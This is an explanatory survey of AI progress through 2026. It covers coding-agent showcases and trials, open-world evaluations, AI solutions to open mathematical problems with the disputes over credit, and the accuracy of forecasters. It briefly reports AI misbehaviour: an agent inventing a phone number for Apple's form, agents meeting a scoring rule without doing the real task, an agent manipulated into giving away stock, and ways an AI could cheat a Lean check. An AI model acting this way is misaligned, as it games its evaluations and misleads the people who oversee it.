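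Cursor soon fixed this. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that Willison followed the new instructions and got a working browser, which displayed Google's home page mostly correctly but with a huge plus sign near the search button. In a later interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said he had let the agents save versions with small errors because requiring every version to compile would have held up the work. The interview also revealed that an agent had switched off JavaScript, which most modern sites need, and that the agents had used existing libraries for parts of the page layout. Lin said he had never meant the browser for real use and had built it to study how large groups of agents work together.

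*Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* includes comments from Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, who was impressed that the browser worked at all but called it bloated, because two other new browser projects did much more with about a million lines each. The critic embedding-shapes then made a stronger case that the code was bloated by building a basic browser with a single agent in three days. It had 20,000 lines and used no outside libraries except those the operating system provides. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found that it displayed his site well.

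This second browser was better evidence than Cursor's of what coding agents could do, although its author began the project annoyed by the hype. It also showed that the result did not require the million lines of code and thousands of agents that had attracted most of the attention. But a skilled developer guided the agent throughout, whereas Lin could not steer his agents once they had started.

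### METR's trials with experienced developers

None of these projects can show whether agents save time in ordinary work. The research organisation METR tested this with a randomised trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. When allowed AI, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

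The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The uncertainty range runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been small, but a 20% saving is far outside that range. People's own reports of how much AI speeds them up, which many surveys and testimonials rely on, are therefore weak evidence.

The result applies to developers who knew their projects extremely well and so had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. Most also had little practice with Cursor. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that Quentin Anthony, the only participant with more than 50 hours' experience with the tool, was 38% faster with AI. One person is too few to show that practice made him faster, since he may have had tasks that suited AI.

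METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Neither figure was precise enough to rule out a slowdown. METR also had little confidence in them because some developers had refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial probably underestimated its benefit. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but could not say by how much.

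A trial like this becomes harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. Timing the work is also harder when a developer starts several agents and does something else while they run.

### Code that passes the tests

Writing code faster is useful only if the code is good enough to keep. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified count a repair as correct when it passes automated tests. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is clear, fits the rest of the project and leaves other features working.

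In March 2026, Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR published a comparison of the two standards. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI agents. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another and with earlier decisions, so the researchers measured the agents against that 68% rather than 100%. Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

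The benchmark score thus overstated how much of the agents' work was ready to use, but the agents might have done better with feedback. They had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the fraction may well be different now.

### Open-world evaluations

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. They can be too high because developers can train on tasks that are precise enough to mark automatically. They can be too low when an agent fails for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as being blocked by a CAPTCHA. Benchmarks also have hundreds of tasks, so spending $20,000 on each is impractical.

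They propose adding open-world evaluations, which differ from benchmarks along five dimensions. No single one is decisive, as their own app experiment and Carlini's compiler illustrate:

| Dimension | C compiler | iPhone app |
|---|---|---|
| Openness: does the agent deal with real users or services? | No, it worked in isolation | Yes, with Apple's App Store |
| Complexity and duration | Two weeks of work by 16 agents | 45 minutes of work, then ten days of waiting |
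| Number of tasks | One | One |
| Human intervention | Carlini improved the tests as the agents worked | Five interventions |
| Method of evaluation | Test suites and Carlini's observations | Close reading of the agent's logs |

The first experiment in a series called CRUX tested whether an agent could get through the bureaucracy of publishing software, so the researchers asked for only a simple app. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac, the accounts it needed and OpenClaw, a program that lets a model control a computer. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later.

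People stepped in five times. Apple's rules or the researchers' own safeguards required some of these interventions, and one followed a crash of OpenClaw. Only one was avoidable, when the agent lost track of login details it had received earlier and asked for help, then found another stored key and carried on.

The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 went to developing and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check whether Apple had replied. Much of this expense came from the researchers' choice to have it check every 5 minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, the agent reorganised the checking without being told to, cutting the running cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

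The logs also showed a problem that the successful outcome would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. The researchers could not easily have predicted this, because the agent had asked for help with the login details. They had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple's approval was also weak evidence of quality, since the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing and its screenshot in the store had obvious formatting errors.

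Kapoor and colleagues draw six recommendations from this experiment and earlier ones. Evaluators should state exactly what ability they are testing, which would have avoided much of the argument over the compiler and the browser. Those two projects were good evidence that agents can work productively for days on a well-specified project, but much weaker evidence that the product is fit for use. Evaluators should also record every human intervention, and analyse and publish the logs. They should have a second system watch the agent as it works, since nobody noticed the invented phone number until later. They should do trial runs, which can expose faults in the set-up, and report the cost, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have achieved more.

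For later CRUX experiments, the team planned to examine the automation of AI research, AI governance, more complex software and physical tasks.

### What one success can warn of

Most evaluations measure how well a system does on average. Kapoor and colleagues are more interested in the best an agent can do with plenty of money and with people to clear incidental obstacles. They argue that what is possible today under these conditions may soon be cheap and common, and that institutions need time to prepare. Carlini gives the same reason for testing what models can "just barely achieve". Kapoor's team told Apple about its result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon submit apps in huge numbers.

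One published app does not show how often the agent would succeed. A small business that wants one app by a certain date would need to know that rate, but it hardly matters to someone flooding the store with junk. At $25 an attempt, each published app would cost about $500 even at a 5% success rate, so Apple has reason to worry well before the agent is reliable.

A single success also cannot support the word "soon" in the argument. Navlab 5 steered itself across the United States 25 years before the public could hail a driverless car. Forecasters need to know how fast the ability is improving, and repeating the same project with each new model, as Carlini did with the compiler, can provide some evidence. In Project Vend, which Kapoor and colleagues also review, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small office shop. The shop lost a substantial amount of money in the first phase.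 In the second phase, with newer models, it made a weekly profit, though journalists still talked the agent into giving away stock.

A coding agent's success can look more autonomous than it was if a report leaves out the human help. In one experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, two coding agents had to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both produced solutions that met the scoring rule without doing the real task. One of them succeeded when a person guided it.

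Such evaluations are also a poor way to compare models. With only one or two runs each, luck can affect the results more than ability does, and a task on the live internet changes from year to year as more solutions appear online. Often only the people who run an experiment report on it, and they may be less likely to publish a dull failure.

### Coding agents in late 2026

Coding agents are now ordinary tools. The computer scientist Cal Newport surveyed more than 300 software developers last winter, and most said they had moved from writing code to directing agents. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport (2026) also describes a senior engineer who wrote to him in January that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had cut a week's task to two days. Some months later, the engineer wrote again to say that features he had made with the agent had crashed his company's product twice,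 his boss had threatened to fire him, and he had gone back to writing most of his code by hand.

Newport concludes from a handful of stories, sent by people who chose to write to him, that leaving all coding to AI is not currently sustainable. Some developers who replied to his article disagreed. Several who were building new products said that agents worked very well and that the code had no more faults than human code. But one who maintained complicated reinsurance software had to redo most of the agent's work.

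That difference would explain much of the conflict between the showcases and the measurements. The compiler and the browsers were new projects with published specifications, and nobody depended on them. METR's developers worked on large, old projects with many unwritten requirements, which maintainers also check when they review a change. Even an entirely genuine showcase is therefore better evidence about new software than about the old systems that many companies run on.

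Even with better models, someone still needs to understand the code. Another of Newport's readers used the more recent Claude Fable to fix a difficult bug in an unfamiliar part of a project. He spent several days checking the code, and it passed a strict review by his colleagues. A week later, he could barely explain the fix to his manager.

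## AI solutions to open mathematical problems, 2025 to 2026

A program can pass all its tests and still contain a fault that no test covers, as the compiler that Claude wrote did. But a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so it can confirm an AI's solution to an open problem (one that nobody has yet solved). By November 2026 AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People mostly argued about whether the ideas were new, who deserved the credit, how often the systems failed, and whether anyone understood the answers.

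### Ten solutions that were already in print

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of problems, often with a small cash prize. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. By August 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Some are central to a field, and others are passing remarks that hardly anyone followed up.

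In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The solutions were already on the internet, and Weil deleted the post, as Olson (2025) recounts in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*.

Scientific American reports that the work behind the announcement began when a mathematician named Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems and it directed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. This was useful because "open" on Bloom's site meant roughly that a professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without finding one. It was evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, but not that it could do original mathematics.

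### The first new solutions

In December 2025, two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem 333, which they believed was the first an AI had found entirely on its own. A few hours later someone else pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

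On 4 January 2026, two AI tools produced a proof for Erdős problem 728, which asks when certain numbers divide others. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the proof, and Aristotle corrected minor errors and translated it into a form that a computer could check. Terence Tao called this a milestone because the AI had worked more or less autonomously and nobody could find an earlier solution. However, users of the Erdős Problems website had first had to reconstruct what Erdős meant, because his original wording allowed trivial answers. Mathematicians also soon noticed that the method was very similar to one in a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance, who then showed that his own method solved the problem too.

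A stronger case came later that month. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved Erdős problem 281 with a proof that Tao found "rather different" from earlier ones.

Tao also published several cautions, which The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* summarises. The problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. A 50-year-old problem may never have been seriously attempted. An existing solution may later turn up in the literature. Because people rarely report failures, nobody can work out a success rate from the announcements.

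To account for unreported failures, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at open problems. The recorded success rate was 1% to 2%, with most successes on the easier problems. Even this rate may be too high, because the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, marks a problem as solved when a model produces a claimed solution, whether or not a mathematician has checked it. But a 1% success rate on 700 open problems still gives seven solutions, enough for a steady run of announcements.

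In January, a DeepMind team used Gemini on 700 problems listed as open, solved four of them and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Tao's warning about the literature was well founded, since Gemini found old solutions more than twice as often as it produced new ones.

### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Erdős conjectured that if you place points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Most mathematicians believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics.

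Nine mathematicians examined the proof and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. People soon improved on the result, and Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. Such follow-up work is good evidence that a proof contains a useful idea, which checking its correctness cannot establish.

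Bloom's change of view is also informative because he had criticised the use of his own website as a benchmark. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), he explains that many of the problems AI solved had been obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. But the unit-distance problem was famous and the subject of many papers, and he calls its solution a watershed. After May, one could no longer reasonably say that AI could solve only problems nobody had tried.

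The proof also drew a complaint that came up repeatedly later in the year. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood and her colleagues recognised very similar ideas in the literature that the AI had not credited. She said that it would be professional malpractice for a person who knew of the earlier work not to credit it.

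### What a computer check settles

*Formal verification* means checking a proof line by line with a computer program. Most of the AI results rely on Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true as written, barring a bug in the kernel, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is.

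An AI could still cheat by changing the definition of a prime number so that the theorem becomes trivial, or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. Adamczewski and Bloom prevent this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator keeps its own copy of the theorem and accepts a proof only if the statement and every definition it depends on are identical to that copy. It permits only Lean's three standard axioms and runs the whole proof through the kernel again, where the AI cannot interfere with the check.

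People still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original question. In May, a second DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. All of the agent's proofs were correct, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Problem 741, one of the other three, concerns the "density" of a set, a term with several meanings. The agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third version is still open.

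The absence of a Lean proof is only weak evidence that a result is wrong. OpenAI's proof of the unit-distance result was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the original could cite. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a proof uses someone else's idea, whether the theorem matters, or how many other problems the AI failed to solve.

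### The August results and the charge of misconduct

On 1 August OpenAI announced results on ten more problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI). An internal version of Astra improved the limits on how densely spheres can fill spaces of many dimensions, showed that a long-sought type of mathematical group exists, and settled three Erdős problems, among other results. Each result came with a Lean proof.

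OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), writing on the day of the announcement, took the figure to be less than $2,000 per problem. Neither figure includes the cost of problems that OpenAI tried and failed to solve, and Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many there were.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University read the sphere-packing paper two days later. The first idea it presented as new was to apply the Mellin transform, a mathematical operation, to the functions researchers use for this problem. Miller and a collaborator had published the same step in 2016, and OpenAI had not cited them. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (Miller, 2026), he writes that the 2016 paper was the first result of an obvious Google search. He was still "deeply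 impressed" by OpenAI's mathematical result.

Miller told Scientific American that the omission pointed to research misconduct, and that OpenAI was deliberately and systematically ignoring earlier researchers' work. He offered little evidence that this was deliberate. In his own note he also considered that the cause might be carelessness, or that a model trained on the literature might be unable to identify the sources of its ideas. He had stopped reading on the second page, so he was guessing that the rest of the document had the same fault.

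Others complained too. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step in the result about groups combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, although OpenAI had announced that the main results had seen no progress for at least ten years. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit these ideas properly in the paper, and he blamed the company's publicity. Andreas Thom, an author of the 2019 paper, described the AI's argument as "creative and at the same time elementary".

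OpenAI corrected the statement about ten years without progress. A spokesperson said that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper. The first part of this reply did not address the criticism, which was not about whether the results were correct. By 16 August Miller had still received no answer.

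The missing citations mean that the AI did less by itself than it appeared to. It still contributed something new, because human mathematicians also solve problems by combining known ideas, and nobody had combined these before. Apart from the question of capability, the researchers who did the preparatory work lose credit they need for jobs and grants if a company announces that their field had been stuck for a decade.

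The two sides also disagree about authorship. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics reserves credit for humans, and *mathematics is not rational really* reports that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. OpenAI replied that naming a human author for a proof its system had generated would misrepresent both, and it signs such papers with the company's name.

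### A fixed list of 68 problems

In August Tao wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom took four shortcomings from Tao's lecture on the subject, added a fifth (the last in the table), and designed a benchmark to address all five.

| Shortcoming | What outsiders do not know | What FrontierMath Erdős does |
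|---|---|---|
| Reporting bias | How many problems the AI failed to solve | Reports a result for every problem |
| Costs | How many attempts and how much computing a solution took | Gives each model one attempt, $300 and 72 hours per problem |
| Human scaffolding | How much mathematicians guided the AI | Allows no human guidance and publishes the software |
| Contamination | How much of the solution was already in the literature | Uses only problems that were open in August 2026 |
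| Comparison across models | Which other models could have solved the problem, and since when | Gives every model the same problems and budget |

Bloom chose the problems on his site that he found most interesting and difficult. Each had to be hard enough that a human solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark has 68 formal statements, because it splits two of the 65 problems into parts. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, without internet access, and Comparator checks the answer.

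A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved problem 1, but the team did not count that result because it exceeded the budget they had set in advance. Astra cost about twice as much as they had assumed, which brought the cost of the disproof to $405. Without a preset budget, most people would have counted it.

The team then gave Astra more attempts with a larger budget. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problem 1 in only two of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. All 172 of its attempts on 56 of the remaining statements failed. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 each, compared with roughly $10,000 each in the official run. Most of these problems were therefore either fairly easy for Astra or out of reach, and repeated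 attempts helped with only a few in between.

Epoch AI concluded that AI breakthroughs in mathematics were "real but still fairly uncommon". That was a fair summary for September. The 3% figure probably understates Astra's ability, though, because a model could find a correct argument and then exhaust its budget while translating it into Lean. The list also reflects Bloom's taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, so one new insight might solve several of them.

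First Proof, an independent project that Tao describes, uses expert referees instead of Lean. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but never posted online, and the referees mark the AI systems' written proofs without knowing which system wrote them. In the second round, four systems that were public in May together solved seven of the ten problems acceptably. That rate is much higher than 3%, but First Proof's problems had short solutions and came from ordinary research, whereas Bloom had looked for problems that had defeated specialists for decades.

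### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with the speed at some point growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, even when the force on the fluid is smooth and the total energy stays finite. The flow in the proof is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up.

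Lean confirmed the proof. There was also less room to argue about how to formalize the problem than with Erdős's remarks, because the Clay Institute had published precise versions of it in 2000.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes its method in unusual detail. Groups of agents started on all the unsolved Millennium problems on 1 September. After about 100 agents solved a simpler problem about frictionless fluids, staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the start. Translating the proof into Lean took another 17 hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars.

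The agents produced the mathematics, but people chose the problem, judged which lines of work were promising and redirected the effort. The result is still extraordinary, but it does not show what one agent can do with one prompt. The number of problems attempted is also roughly known, since OpenAI had tried every open Millennium problem and announced a solution to one.

The strategy came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains how they stacked infinitely many smooth flows into one flow that breaks down. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but their combined force was no longer smooth, and the AI overcame this difficulty. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story. Someone who hears only that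 an AI solved a problem about 90 years old will overestimate how much of the work the AI did.

A more bitter dispute concerned how OpenAI came to attempt the problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to prove a related result about frictionless fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI's and said the company had not used their prompts or proofs.

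OpenAI acknowledged that a rumour about a Millennium problem had prompted its effort, and recognised that the pair had reached their own result first. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Nobody outside the company can check either the denial or that possibility. The pair's result was about a different equation, so even if OpenAI had seen it, its system would still have had to find the harder proof.

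Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work. Tao, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), feared that mathematicians would now have reason to stop sharing promising research directions at all. That would also slow AI progress, since AI models learned their mathematics from published work.

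### An audit of 372 solutions

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), people called the event the "Mathpocalypse", and it shocked even the firmest sceptics. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) published *On mass-produced math*, an audit that is a good model for judging a claim of this size.

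They first assessed correctness. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, or about 156, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For the rest, readers had to rely on a written proof. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three papers within 24 hours because of errors. It had also repaired 14 others by the time of the audit, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These 17 known faults are certainly a minimum, since few people could have read more than a handful of the papers in four days.

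Some of the papers also depend on one another. One settles whether any algorithm can determine, for every equation of a certain kind, if it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed. If each of the three papers had a 95% chance of being correct, there would be about an 86% chance that all three were correct. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes trust in mathematics as moving from human referees to Lean, but most of the October papers still needed referees.

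The success rate was easier to establish than for any earlier release, because OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model produced results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of the 372, which is about 5.9% of all the problems, and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Leech and colleagues call the 9.3% rate "insanely impressive". An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%, but on a different set of problems, so the drop does not mean that the model had become worse.

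OpenAI disclosed much less about how the model had worked. It published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with summaries of the model's attempts at those ten problems. The company called the summaries "reasoning traces", but the auditors reject that label because a summary leaves out most of what the model tried. Outsiders also could not run the model, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that researchers objected to this.

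According to OpenAI's account in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The model produced a result on about one problem in eleven, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 including failures. That is still a tiny fraction of what OpenAI had spent on Navier–Stokes a month earlier, and it counters the suspicion that only enormous teams of agents could solve important problems.

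The auditors also asked how general the results were. Only 78 of the 372 results in the October release, or 21%, were counterexamples, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI is good at searching for exceptions but poor at general arguments. Several of the year's best-known results could have raised that suspicion, because they refuted conjectures, which takes only one counterexample. One was the unit-distance result. Another was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Alpöge presented it in July and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5.

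An audit based on OpenAI's own list of 4,000 problems cannot show how hard those problems were. The release contained results on 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI models had drawn up that ranking. Bloom's list is a better check because an expert chose it before the release. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the list's 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Two months earlier the number was five, counting every attempt Epoch had made. The $300 budget did not apply to the later solutions, and OpenAI could have targeted the public list, so 17 is not a benchmark score. But selection of easy problems by the company does not easily explain the increase.

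### The Riemann hypothesis

One paper in the October release concerned the Riemann zeta function. The function's zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line, where a quantity called the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros in the strip around this line only in a narrowing sliver at its edges. The new paper proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

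This claim was one of the easiest to trust in the release, even though the paper was 199 pages long. The Lean version of the theorem is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which left little room for a mistake in the statement. Someone outside the company also repeated the Lean check. According to Leech and colleagues, the mathematician Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis.

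A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November 2026. Both results limit the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x. The October result limits it to roughly x^(7/8), and the Riemann hypothesis limits it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^24, the bound falls from about 10^21 to about 10^12.

By then the results had resolved Tao's January doubts about difficulty and neglect, since many mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis for generations. Missed literature was also a minor worry for the most famous problems, because specialists would almost certainly have known of a published solution. Epoch's benchmark and OpenAI's figure of 4,000 problems had improved reporting, but outsiders still depended on the companies for most information about failed attempts, computing and human guidance. Solving more famous problems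 could not settle the complaints about credit, and it made the last objection more pressing.

### Solving problems and understanding them

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao was among them. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that this harms mathematics because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

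Tao had set out the argument in August. Until recently, solving a hard problem usually brought other benefits. Mathematicians invented new techniques, students learned them, and someone eventually wrote the textbook. Solutions were therefore a good measure of progress. A company that aims only at solutions can get them without these other benefits. Tao writes that once a proof exists, someone still has to check it, explain it clearly, persuade other mathematicians to absorb it, and work it into the standard theory of the field. AI has greatly sped up checking, but he expects proofs to pile up before the later steps.

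Tao finds that AI-written proofs often spend pages on trivial points and hurry through the new idea, and that their uniform polish hides which parts were difficult. Buckmaster described the first AI proof Alpöge sent him as "the most horrendous I have ever read". He also apologised that one of the papers they had rushed out was "AI slop", even though Lean had verified their result.

The medallists' complaint matters more for predicting what AI's new capability will do for science. It is no reason to doubt that AI has gained the capability, and the medallists did not offer it as one. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures how well an AI solves problems but not how well it finds them. They quote Litt, who says that in his own research, discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. None of the results from October 2025 to November 2026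 directly tested the ability to find problems, since people had posed all the famous ones long before.

Problem 1 on Bloom's site shows how much work can remain after a correct proof. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set of n numbers can be. Starting at 1 and doubling gives a largest number of 2^(n−1), which is 8 for four numbers, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and their largest is only 7. In 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

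Its proof gives no indication of how large such a set has to be. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. He thinks a little more work would probably supply the missing sizes. He has posted an informal explanation on his website to serve until experts write a full paper.

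## How accurate forecasters of AI progress have been

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey. The median estimate was off by about 28 years, but this is only one miss, and people forecast other kinds of AI progress much better.

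### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022 superforecasters gave a 9.3% probability to the result that AI later achieved on the MATH benchmark, and domain experts gave it 21.4%. If the result is treated as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.62. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Both groups did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

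A single miss may only be bad luck, so researchers average a forecaster's accuracy scores over many questions and compare the average with that of a simple rule, such as assuming that the present trend will continue. If the forecast is a number, such as next year's best score on a test, they usually compare the actual result with the forecaster's median estimate.

### Forecasts of test scores from 2021 to 2025

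In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started an early contest in which paid forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. They expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022, but the best models scored 50.3% and 67.5%. The MATH score was close to their forecast for 2025, and by mid-2023 the best MMLU score had passed their 2025 forecast. They were slightly too optimistic on a third benchmark, which tests whether a system can recognise images altered to fool it, predicting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

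In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts debated threats to humanity, with incentives for accuracy and for persuasive argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or contests: MATH, MMLU, the reading test QuALITY, and the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters gave the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Treating each result as a yes-or-no event gives average Brier scores of 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts.

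The four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because the same improvement in language models was behind them all. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. Individual participants in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat trend extrapolation. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

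The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Someone's accurate forecast of the MATH score is therefore little reason to trust their views on human extinction more.

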